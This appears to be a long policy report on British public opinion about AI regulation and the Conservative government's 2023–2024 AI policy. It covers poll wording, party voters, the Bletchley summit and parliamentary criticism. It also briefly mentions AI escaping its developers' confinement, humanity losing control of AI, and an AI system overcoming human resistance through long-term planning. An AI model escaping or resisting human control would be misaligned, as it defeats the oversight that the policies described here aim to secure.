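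The 2025 poll also measured support for banning AI with particular dangerous abilities. Support was highest, at 75%, for banning AI that could escape the computer systems its developers confine it to. It was 63% for AI that could repeatedly improve itself. People seem more willing to ban an ability that sounds like a malfunction than one that sounds like progress. A ban on AI that can escape would also cost companies less, because developers don't sell that ability as a feature.

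A survey whose sponsor had no such campaign also found little enthusiasm for superintelligence. In Public First's polling for the Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024), 21% of UK adults thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The other 79% include people with no view, so the figure does not show how many wanted a ban. Since 40% said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence, many respondents must have been judging the goal within moments of hearing about it.

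### The same policy, worded differently

Comparing questions on similar policies shows how much the wording matters. The table groups seven questions under three policies. The polls took place at different times, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Policy | What the pollster asked | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Support for mandatory testing by AISI | ControlAI, January 2025 | 82% support |
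| Safety testing | Support for mandatory testing | Ada, reported by Parker, late 2025 | 82% support |
| Safety testing | Which rules, from a list, should be in place to prevent rogue AI | YouGov, summer 2026 | 61% stricter regulation of testing, 42% outside audits before release |
| Safety at the price of delay | Whether products should wait until proved safe, even if this slows things down | Ada, reported by Parker, late 2025 | 89% agree |
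| Safety at the price of delay | Whether to regulate AI firms closely, even if this slows development and innovation | King's College London, April 2026 | 66% support |
| Limits on sharing data | Concern about public bodies sharing data about people with companies to train AI | Ada Lovelace Institute, November 2024 | 83% concerned |
| Limits on sharing data | Choice between sharing anonymised health data for new treatments and not sharing it with companies | Stone, December 2025 | About 48% against sharing, 41% for, 11% unsure |

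Polls for two sponsors each found 82% support for testing when they asked about it directly. When YouGov included it in a list of safeguards, 61% chose stricter regulation of testing and 42% chose independent audits before release. The percentages for the whole list add up to far more than 100, so people could choose several safeguards. But a list encourages people to pick the measures they think most useful, while a direct question invites them to approve of one measure. YouGov's question was also about a particular danger, which some people may not think testing would prevent.

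The two questions about delay describe almost the same drawback, but their results are 23 points apart. Much of the gap probably comes from the different benefits they describe. Almost nobody wants a company to sell an unsafe product, so Ada's question gives people an easy reason to accept a delay. The 66% figure in King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* comes from a question about close regulation of companies, which people can oppose without seeming careless about safety.

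Parker reports that 38% of respondents to Ada's poll agreed it was important to keep up with other countries on AI, "even if this means lighter rules". Added to the 89% who put safety before speed, that makes 127%, so at least 27% must have agreed with both statements. The two are not strictly contradictory, because someone might want lighter rules in general but firm proof of safety. Still, they support opposing approaches to regulation, and a minister could cite either as what the public wants.

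Similarly, in ControlAI's 2023 poll, 60% supported preventing AI from ever becoming superhuman, while 57% supported slowing the increase in its capabilities and 24% opposed slowing it. This is odd because slowing AI down is the milder step and ought to attract more support. The word "superhuman" brings a threat to mind, whereas "slowing down" may suggest giving up something useful.

Reported support also depends on how a pollster treats "don't know" answers. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, while 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. Leaving out the undecided would make support look nearly unanimous, at 90% (74 out of 82).

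The largest shift in the table concerns data. In the 2024 survey, 83% of people were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with companies to train AI. Opposition was lower, at about 48%, in response to Stone's question about health records, which included a promise of anonymity and mentioned new treatments and better care. People should, if anything, be warier about sharing health records than public-sector data in general. Much of the difference is probably due to the question's wording, which gave people a reason to share the data and an alternative to objecting that sounded equally respectable.

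### What citizens' panels have asked for

Unlike a poll, a citizens' panel records what people think after they have studied a question. Organisers recruit a small group that resembles the population, let its members question experts, often over several days, and ask them to agree on recommendations.

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Eleven members of the public attended expert discussions, then recommended a global body to govern AI and a central role for citizens in governing it in Britain.

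The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of research, found that people want diverse groups to take part in decisions about AI. In the 2024 survey, 50% said that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% said that they did. The University of Cambridge's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, drawing on almost a decade of public dialogues, reports that people consistently ask for AI that improves health, strengthens communities and supports democracy. A poll on whether rules should be stricter or looser would miss this demand, which concerns what AI is for.

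Panels cannot replace polls, because eleven people are too few to yield a meaningful percentage and the organisers influence the outcome by choosing the experts and the questions. Members also become less typical of the public as they learn about AI, so their recommendations are evidence of what voters might want if they had time to study it.

### Are people just saying yes?

A sceptic could argue that all this support for regulation means little, because respondents lose nothing by agreeing and many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Few have thought about the policies. In October 2023, 82% of ControlAI's respondents gave a definite opinion on registering training runs, but a month later about half of Britons told YouGov that they had little or no understanding of what AI is. ControlAI reported that voters supported every regulation it proposed and took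 this as a sign of consensus, but the results would look the same if people said yes out of habit.

Large majorities still favour regulation when people cannot simply say yes. Stone prevented this by making people choose between opposing statements, and 85% chose strong laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred trusting companies to innovate responsibly. Respondents also did not automatically take the more protective side. They rejected a national digital ID by only 51% to 35% and were almost evenly divided on NHS data. If they had been agreeing with anything that sounded cautious, those results should have been as one-sided as the rest.

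Support does not always weaken when a question mentions a drawback. Respondents to the 2024 survey were told that AI can make faster and more accurate decisions than humans, but that explaining those decisions may not always be possible. Just 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation, and the answers had changed little since the first round. Surveys by sponsors with different aims also find majorities on the same side. Stone notes that most respondents to the survey by the Tony Blair Institute, which wants faster adoption of AI, thought the government rather than companies should be mainly responsible for making AI safe.

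Stone goes too far, though, in presenting 62%, 72%, 89% and his own 85% as a single rising trend. Only the first two come from the same question, which asked about comfort. The 89% comes from a statement about putting safety before speed and the 85% from a choice between two statements, so these last two figures cannot show that support kept rising after 2024.

Experts also disagree about how much delay the public wants. Elena Simperl of King's College London, quoted in Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*, said the public was asking for AI to be done better, not for a slowdown. In the King's survey, 66% accepted slower progress if it meant close regulation, which is indeed different from wanting slower progress for its own sake. But Simperl's reading is hard to reconcile with the 65% who told Stone that AI was moving too fast.

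Figures near 90% exaggerate how firmly people hold their views. Judging by the tougher questions, between about three-fifths and four-fifths of the public want the government to impose stricter rules on AI companies. None of these pollsters said how long safety checks would delay AI tools or what people would lose as a result. It is easier to agree that checks may "slow things down" than to agree to wait two more years for a tool that detects cancer earlier. In the 2024 survey, 86% of people thought that using AI to assess cancer risk was beneficial.

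## Party voters, and whether AI changes votes

Similar shares of people on the left and right of British politics want rules for AI, although the two groups disagree about some uses of it and about taxing it. Hardly anyone names AI as one of the most important issues facing the country. Only weak evidence supports campaigners' argument that a party could still win votes by regulating it.

### Left and right, libertarian and authoritarian

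The most detailed British study of how politics relates to views on AI is a chapter in *BSA 42*, part of the long-running British Social Attitudes series of reports on public opinion. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) compared respondents by political outlook, using the autumn 2024 survey that produced the 72% figure on laws and regulations.

Members of the survey panel had already answered two standard sets of questions. One places people on a scale from left to right, and the other on a scale from libertarian (here, an emphasis on individual freedom and rights) to authoritarian (a preference for security and social order). The researchers compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. Each third contained about 1,080 people.

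Respondents gave each of eight uses of AI two ratings, one for how beneficial it was and one for how much it concerned them. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a net score between −3 and +3, which is positive when the benefit outweighs the concern. These are the averages:

| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
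| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models, such as ChatGPT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding who can claim welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

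The right was more positive than the left about everything except driverless cars, which both disliked equally. The gap was widest for welfare decisions and police facial recognition, and almost vanished for cancer. The gap came mainly from the left's greater concern, not from disagreement about benefits. For example, 36% of the left and 35% of the right thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, but 68% of the left and 59% of the right were concerned about them.

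Respondents on the left were more likely than those on the right to worry about harm to people. When they picked their concerns from a list, 63% of the left and 45% of the right chose false accusations resulting from facial recognition. For welfare decisions, 23% of the left and 8% of the right chose discrimination, and for robotic carers, 62% and 44% chose job losses.

Authoritarians were much keener than libertarians on AI that helps the state to police people or check their claims, but less keen on driverless cars and robotic carers.

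Most of these differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills, but they were small compared with the differences of opinion within each group. Politics and those other traits together accounted for 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition and 1% for mental health chatbots.

People disagreed less about regulation. At least two-thirds of every group said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI: 76% of the left, 70% of the right, 77% of libertarians and 67% of authoritarians. Approval by a government regulator would reassure 54% to 58% of each group. Sippy and colleagues slightly overstate the agreement when they describe support for regulation as equally high on the left and right. In groups of this size, chance could plausibly explain a gap of about 4 points, but not the 6-point gap between left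 and right or the 10-point gap between libertarians and authoritarians.

People's answers were more closely related to their digital skills and income than to their politics. The odds of choosing laws and regulations were about 70% higher for people with basic digital skills than for those without, and higher by about the same amount for people with a household income above £1,500 a month. The odds were about a fifth lower for each step towards the authoritarian end of the scale.

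American studies cited in the chapter found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. The British right is less worried than the left and nearly as likely to find laws reassuring, so a right-wing British party has less reason than an American one to expect its voters to object to AI rules. But the chapter measures people's outlook rather than how they vote, and any party's voters are spread along both scales. It also predates most of the recent rise in worry.

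### Taxing AI, and how large a gap between parties must be

In a 2026 YouGov poll, 47% of respondents supported a tax on work done by AI instead of humans, and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024, 38% among Conservative voters and 34% among Reform UK voters.

To judge these gaps, a reader needs to know how many voters of each party took part. Suppose there were 200. The margin of error for each party's figure is then at most

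1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. The margin for a gap between two parties is larger, because both figures can be wrong. The two margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(6.9² + 6.9²) ≈ 9.8

A gap between two parties' voters must therefore be about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 4-point gap between Conservative voters (38%) and Reform voters (34%) is too small to rule out chance. But a typical figure for the three parties on the left and centre is 56%, which is 22 points above Reform's, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

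A poll may include far fewer than 200 voters for each of the smaller parties. Among the 1,427 people in Verian's poll, 8% had voted Reform and 5% Green, or about 114 and 71 people. A gap between these two groups would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Confirming a gap of 4 points would take about 1,100 voters from each party. If 8% of adults had voted Reform, as in Verian's poll, a pollster would have to interview nearly 14,000 adults to find that many Reform voters.

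Comparing more parties also makes a false difference more likely. Five parties make ten pairs, so even if their voters all held identical views, there would be more than a one in four chance that at least one pair would appear to differ by more than the margin of error. A headline about the one surprising gap in a table of party voters may be based on such a chance result.

Reform voters were split on the tax, with 34% for and 31% against. Conservatives favoured it by 38% to 27%, but in a sample of 200 voters, chance alone could just about produce an 11-point lead. About a third of each party's voters took neither side.

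The tax question is also a poor guide to opinion on safety rules. Left and right disagree about taxing business whether or not AI is involved, and a Reform voter can oppose this tax and still want the government to stop a dangerous product. Even so, opponents of the tax did not outnumber supporters among any of these parties' voters.

### Six groups of voters

Stone's survey of December 2025, the UK AI Compass, sorted people by how they felt about AI rather than by party. The method, latent class analysis, looks for people who answer many questions in similar patterns. The researcher then settles on a number of groups that fits the data and makes sense. The full report, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, describes six:

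| Group | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI tools | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | 41% trust the government to control AI |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | 38% trust the government to control AI |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | 40% would vote Green |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 34% would vote Reform |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 28% would vote Green, 25% Reform |
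| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | 40% would vote Reform |

The groups show that people worried about AI do not all belong to one political camp. They include well-educated Green voters who use AI regularly and retired Reform voters who have never tried it. Diffusion presents the groups as better predictors of policy views than any demographic trait, but this is partly circular because Stone built them from answers about AI, which will predict other answers about AI.

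The survey also included a wording experiment, and party supporters responded to it differently. A random third of respondents were asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities. Another third saw the same question with the words "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest saw it with "before China does". Among people intending to vote Green, the share answering "extremely" or "very" important was 37% for the plain question, 57% when it mentioned the United States and 34% when it mentioned China. Among Reform supporters, the shares were 53%, 57% and 69%.

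Roughly 150 Green and 200 Reform supporters saw each version, so the 20-point rise among Greens and the 16-point rise among Reform supporters are probably real. Diffusion also warns that mentioning the wrong country "backfires". Its evidence is a fall from 39% to 31% when people who had voted Green in 2024 read about China. Only about 55 of them saw each version, so chance alone could produce an 18-point difference.

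Stone's survey included 400 extra interviews with voters in marginal seats, which he defined as those where the winner's lead in 2024 was under 3 percentage points. Reform had 34% support in these seats and 25% elsewhere, while the Greens had 15% and 20%. Voters in marginals were 11 points more likely to want tighter restrictions on children's use of AI, but only 3 points more likely to want government powers over AI companies, which is within the margin of error. They seem to want about as much regulation as everyone else. Reform's strength in these seats is not evidence that AI helped the party, because marginal seats differ from others in many ways.

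### Are worried voters leaving Labour?

Diffusion's boldest claim is that anxiety about AI "is reshaping the electoral map". Only about 44% of those who said they voted Labour in 2024 would do so again. The people leaving were much more concerned about AI than those staying, saw more risks in it and were more likely to think it was moving too fast.

This does not show that AI made these voters leave Labour. Someone who has lost faith in a government may expect it to mishandle everything, including AI, and so be both more worried about AI and more willing to switch parties. Diffusion accepts that AI is not the only cause. Interviewing the same voters repeatedly would give better evidence, by showing whether those who became worried about AI were more likely to leave Labour afterwards than similar voters who had not become worried.

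A third of the survey's respondents said they had voted Labour in 2024, but the true share was 19% of adults according to Verian's population figures, which include non-voters. Either the survey attracted too many voters or some respondents misremembered whether or how they had voted. Stone did not weight the results by past vote, so some of the people counted as leaving Labour may never have voted for it.

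According to Diffusion, worried voters move to the Greens if they think the state can still act, and to Reform if they have given up on it. The regional figures on trust fit this poorly. Reform's support rose most in Scotland, by 21 points, although the share of Scots with no trust at all in the government to control AI (51%) was close to the national figure of 48%. In the East Midlands, 64% had no trust, yet Reform gained only 11 points. The Alarmed Populists also split almost evenly between the Greens and Reform, although just 3% of them trust the government on AI.

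### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Each month, Ipsos phones about 1,000 adults and asks them, without offering a list, to name the most important issue facing Britain and then any other important issues. In its *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), 2%, or about 20 people, mentioned "AI / Technology" at all, and fewer than one in 200 named it as the most important issue. By comparison, 41% mentioned immigration, 34% the economy, 24% the NHS, 3% transport and 3% childcare.

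That reading came before AI companies' warnings in September 2026, and AI may have risen as a concern since. Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) lists the eleven leading issues, the last at 11%, and AI is not among them. In October, the top concerns were immigration (40%), the economy (31%) and inflation (30%), according to Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026). Inflation rose seven points in November to draw level with immigration.

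Surveys that ask people to choose from a list of issues give similar results. YouGov's *The most important issues facing the country 2011-2026* asks people to tick up to three. In Stone's survey on which issues mattered most, the cost of living came first at 29%, followed by immigration (23%), the NHS (17%) and jobs (11%). AI was in the low single digits, which Diffusion itself calls "effectively non-existent".

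ONS lets people choose as many issues as they like, so its percentages are much higher. In June 2026, 88% chose the cost of living, 78% the NHS and 70% the economy. The same three issues led in interviews between 7 October and 1 November, at 90%, 79% and 71%. Neither bulletin includes AI among the issues, even though 38% of the June respondents thought it had more risks than benefits.

Climate change shows how hard it is for a less immediate problem to climb these rankings. Ipsos' *Immigration remains Britain's biggest issue* (2026) reports that concern about climate and the environment rose five points in August, during a 37-day heatwave, but reached only 13%. Among Green supporters it was 38%, while 81% of Reform supporters named immigration. A party can build a campaign on an issue that so many of its own supporters name. Only 2% of all adults named AI in January, so it cannot have had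 a following on that scale in any of the larger parties.

AI may still affect how people see other issues. In the ONS series, the share calling employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% a year later and 54% in June 2026, before falling to 51% in the autumn. The Work Foundation suggested that AI was adding to fears about an already slowing job market, but noted that the wider evidence on whether AI is causing unemployment is inconclusive. Participants in Diffusion's focus groups also connected AI with prices that vary between customers and with software that rejects job applications.

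Diffusion therefore argues that AI matters to voters as part of the cost of living, jobs and the NHS. The argument has some merit, since someone who fears losing work to AI would probably tell Ipsos they are worried about unemployment. But it can make almost any issue look important, because energy policy, trade and tax also affect prices and jobs. A voter who is angry about a rejected job application also may not want new duties on the developers of frontier models.

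### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Pollsters have usually asked whether people trust the government or its leader on AI, rather than which party would handle it best. In a Survation poll of 1,072 adults for Autonomy Institute's *Polling* (2025), 55% did not trust Keir Starmer to ensure that AI benefits society as a whole, while 35% did. Without matching figures for Kemi Badenoch or Nigel Farage, the result does not show that another party had an advantage. It may also have reflected opinions of Starmer more than of his AI policy. By December 2025 he was near the bottom of Diffusion's popularity ranking of public figures and institutions.

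The public opinion research group More in Common found that Labour voters trusted new technologies more than other voters did. A Freshwater Strategy poll, reported in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, found that they were also the most likely to use AI assistants. If the voters who have left Labour are more worried about AI than those who stayed, as Stone's survey suggests, the party will hear less demand for AI rules from its remaining supporters than from the people it needs to win back.

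Voters may prefer to trust someone other than a party. Independent regulators had the highest net rating (favourable minus unfavourable answers) of any institution in Diffusion's survey, at +26. AISI's net rating was −8, but 54% of people had no opinion of it. Diffusion concludes that AI policy is "politically unclaimed" and that the first party to make a credible claim to it would benefit.

### Would regulating AI win votes?

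Ritchie, a Labour sympathiser who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a bill could attract both Reform and Green voters, because support for stronger laws extends across every party and region. Even among the Market Optimists, 79% want them. A new regulator, Ritchie adds, would also show voters that Labour puts the public before American technology companies. Ritchie predicts that AI will be a major issue on the doorstep by 2029 at the latest, driven by concern about jobs, distrust of big technology companies and growing awareness of the risks, but concedes that it is not yet the main topic there.

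Diffusion adds that supporters of regulation are more politically active than its opponents. In the previous year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, while 45% of Market Optimists had taken no political action. Diffusion infers that voters who want strong rules will punish a party that fails to deliver them, and that most other voters will not react. But the petitions could have been about any issue, so these figures do not show that anyone acted because of AI.

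Ritchie and Diffusion both recommend presenting regulation as a way to rein in billionaires. In the survey, 64% preferred to "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" and 27% preferred to support business and engineers to drive growth. Majorities of people intending to vote Green (90%), Labour (62%) and Reform (55%) chose the first option, while Conservatives were evenly divided. But neither option mentioned AI, and few people would defend "unchecked" power. The result shows that Green and Reform voters share a dislike of billionaires, but it does not show that an AI bill would change their votes.

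Respondents also rated how persuasive they found five messages about AI, on a scale from 0 to 100. The message about protecting creators' copyright averaged 75 and one about workers averaged 72. Diffusion says its message on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, was among those that underperformed, because the stakes felt speculative. This is a problem for anyone hoping to win votes with Labour's 2024 pledge, since rules for the most powerful models have more to do with catastrophic risks than with copyright.

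The opposite case starts from the same broad support. If most voters in every party want stricter rules, a party that promises them pleases many people but gains a vote only from someone who cares enough to switch, sees that the other parties offer less and believes the promise. Few voters are likely to meet all three conditions. Even if everyone who named AI to Ipsos in January wanted stricter rules, they would make up only about one in 30 or 40 of the people who want them. But the companies that would have to obey the rules have a strong reason to lobby ministers. A government can therefore disappoint most of the public on AI without losing many votes, while a bill would immediately start an argument with the industry.

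Small numbers of voters can still decide close seats. Each voter who switches from the winning party to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so in a seat won by 3 points, just over 1.5% of voters could change the result. But the few people who consider AI a high priority live all over the country and support different parties, and some may want Britain to adopt AI faster.

The evidence so far better supports the view that parties have little to gain, but this depends on AI staying near the bottom of voters' concerns. That could change quickly, as concern about inflation did when it rose seven points in one month. Ritchie predicts that every year until 2029 will bring an AI incident that impresses the public more than Mythos, the Anthropic model that uncovered thousands of unknown security flaws in 2026. An attack that closed hospitals or emptied bank accounts would make rules for developers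 an obvious demand. If AI instead affects voters through redundancies, they may care more about retraining or a tax on automated work, neither of which was in Labour's pledge on frontier developers.

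## The Conservatives in government, 2023 to 2024

Rishi Sunak's government chose not to pass a general law on AI. It also persuaded the United States, China and 25 other countries to join Britain in warning that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Ministers defended both by arguing that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write good rules for it, so governments should first find out what the models could do.

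### The white paper of March 2023

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, published the government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right. A central team in government would look for risks that no regulator covered.

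The principles had no legal force, and regulators could decide how to apply them. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles, unless the voluntary approach worked well without one. The duty would have bound only the regulators, not the companies that build AI.

Ministers preferred to regulate uses of AI because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Summarising an article, for example, is less risky than giving medical advice. They also feared that an early law would burden businesses. They treated public worry mainly as an obstacle to growth, reasoning that people who did not trust AI would be reluctant to use it and Britain would miss out on the benefits. A government with this view will want to reassure people, and may not think it needs a law to do so.

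This approach suited large language models least. Ministers accepted that no single regulator was likely to cover them, and that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product built on it. They still thought it "premature" to regulate these models specifically, but raised the possibility of making developers report models above a certain size. They mentioned existential risk only briefly, as one of several unlikely but severe dangers for the central team to monitor.

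### From taskforce to institute

Within seven months, extreme risk moved from that brief mention to the centre of government policy. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) describes this change. On 24 April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose early aims included building British capabilities and encouraging the use of safe models. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of experts signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

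Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became head of the taskforce later that month. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its work on the risks of the most advanced models. AISI replaced it in November and continued the safety research, while Donelan's department took back the work of spreading AI through the public sector and strengthening British capabilities.

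The government also disbanded two groups of outside advisers on the wider benefits of AI. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the Lords committee that the government needed to be more agile and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. AISI, meanwhile, was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, about 87% of it for capital spending rather than running costs such as salaries.

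### Sunak's case against rushing

Sunak explained his reasoning in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he believed leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers had themselves given warnings.

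Sunak argued that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models fastest. Although this sounds like an argument for a law, he said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. AISI would test the models and build that understanding. He offered the public "peace of mind" three times in the speech.

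Not understanding a technology is a good reason to avoid writing detailed technical limits into law, because they may be wrong or soon out of date. It is a weaker reason for not making companies share their test results, since that would help the government to learn. Four days after the speech, President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the American government. (Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

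In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Sunak's premise that nobody understands AI. He called it "overly bleak" because much research already explained how AI works and its main social and ethical risks. Benjamin Reid of the CBI (2023), which lobbies for employers, responded more favourably. He welcomed the promise not to rush, but also asked for effective governance of AI already in use. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, similarly urged ministers to prepare Britain for AI as well as lead an international discussion of its risks.

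### The Bletchley Park summit

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak had invited China despite objections, arguing that a serious strategy had to try to involve every leading AI power. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did Britain, the United States, 25 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together on the risks. The declaration did not oblige any country to pass a law.

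Some governments and companies also agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before and after release. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the consultation on its white paper, described the summit's results. Leading companies had promised AISI priority access to their systems, and seven had published their safety policies before the summit at Donelan's request. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, would chair an international report on the science of AI safety. South Korea agreed to host the next summit jointly with Britain, and France agreed to host the one after.

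Sunak had therefore obtained promises of access without threatening companies with a law. But AISI could not enforce them, and Camrose acknowledged to the Lords committee that the government had no testing agreements with Chinese companies.

The King's Speech, five days after the summit, contained no bill on frontier AI but included one on self-driving vehicles, which became law in May 2024. Ministers were willing to legislate for a particular use of AI while relying on voluntary commitments from the developers of general-purpose models.

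### When ministers said they would legislate

In the consultation response of 6 February 2024, ministers still opposed an immediate law but now said that every country would eventually need one. They would aim any binding rules at the small number of companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers wrote that these companies had the least clear legal responsibilities of any developers, and that their models posed some of the greatest potential risks.

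To show the problem, they described a fictional accountancy firm buying a recruitment tool that discriminates against applicants. A British company had built the tool on a foreign developer's model, which had learned from biased employment data. The accountancy firm would usually be legally responsible, and in some cases the British toolmaker, but the foreign developer would probably escape liability.

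The response set several conditions for new legislation. The table sets them beside what ministers knew or had decided by then.

| Condition | Position in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | Ministers thought current rules might miss significant risks, but AISI had only just begun testing |
| The government cannot be confident that all relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively | Seven companies had published safety policies, and leading developers had promised AISI access |
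| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks | Many regulators could struggle to enforce rules against developers |
| Ministers have identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks | They had ideas for possible duties but had not chosen any |
| The measures would reduce risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition | Ministers could not judge this before choosing the measures |

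Ministers argued for waiting because the risks were not yet well enough understood, but they did not address the conditions one by one. They said a law made too soon might fail to deal with the real dangers, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. But they also warned that competition between companies could weaken voluntary safety measures, and when they described regulators' difficulties, they nearly conceded that the third condition had been met.

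The last two conditions depended largely on the government's own progress in designing a law. Ministers suggested deciding which models to cover by combining the computing power used in training with tests of dangerous capabilities, and adjusting the thresholds as models improved. Developers above the threshold might have to disclose information about their training data or meet standards for managing risk. Ministers had not decided how to enforce such duties, or when a company should have to pause development. They promised an update by the end of 2024. But there was no deadline for legislation and no independent body to decide whether the conditions had been met, so a government could delay indefinitely and still keep to its stated policy.

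### Criticism from the Lords

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Tina Stowell, published its report on 2 February 2024, four days before the consultation response. After hearing from 41 expert witnesses, the committee supported the white paper's approach but found that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more support for AI businesses and universities, partly because a country that does not build models may lack the skills to test them.

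It also thought that ministers were neglecting the regulators on whom the white paper depended. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with discrimination by AI systems, had no AI governance specialists. Eight months after the white paper, regulators still did not know how the promised central team would work. In February, the government offered £10 million to improve all regulators' AI skills, a tenth of what it had allocated to AISI for two years.

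The committee thought an AI catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain was unlikely within three years, but warned that nobody had agreed what the warning signs would be. It called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and judged such a disaster highly unlikely within a decade. The law firm Burges Salmon quoted Stowell as warning that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush" through caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

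The evidence was less settled than these judgments suggest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the committee that language models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, which he thought an AI system would have to do to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve this.

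The committee called for mandatory tests of high-risk models and said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. It pointed out that company leaders could change overnight, as the recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown, and that the government had no clear power to make a company withdraw a dangerous model. Yet it thought the technology was too new for extensive legislation aimed only at large language models. It considered the government too preoccupied with extreme risks, but wanted stronger powers over the most capable models than ministers were ready to take.

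Some of the government's advisers had already answered the charge of imbalance. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, told the committee that policy remained balanced even though public rhetoric had changed. Hogarth thought the national security risks were urgent enough to come first. Camrose conceded that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk.

In the formal reply, Donelan (2024) said the government had invested over £3.5 billion in AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion in computing facilities and only £100 million in AISI. These figures are a good answer to the claim that safety was crowding out investment, but a weaker one to the complaint about ministers' attention, because spending does not measure attention. Donelan agreed that it was too early for a law on language models and that binding measures would eventually be necessary. She also reported early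 findings that existing law could make it hard to hold developers to account for risks their models created.

Stowell replied on 2 May, calling the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. The committee had wanted ministers to stop technology companies from using creators' work without permission, which voluntary safety testing did not address.

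### Criticism from the Commons

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more concerned that the government's safety policy lacked force. In August 2023 the committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, urged ministers to include an AI bill in the King's Speech that November. Its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence*, appeared on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called a general election.

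By then, Politico had reported that several leading companies had not given AISI access to models before release. The committee said it was concerned about this and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access and publish their reasons. The committee had not established which companies had refused. But if the reports were right, AISI could not do the early testing that Sunak had offered as an alternative to rushing into law. The reports were also directly relevant to ministers' own test for legislation, which depended on whether *all* relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.

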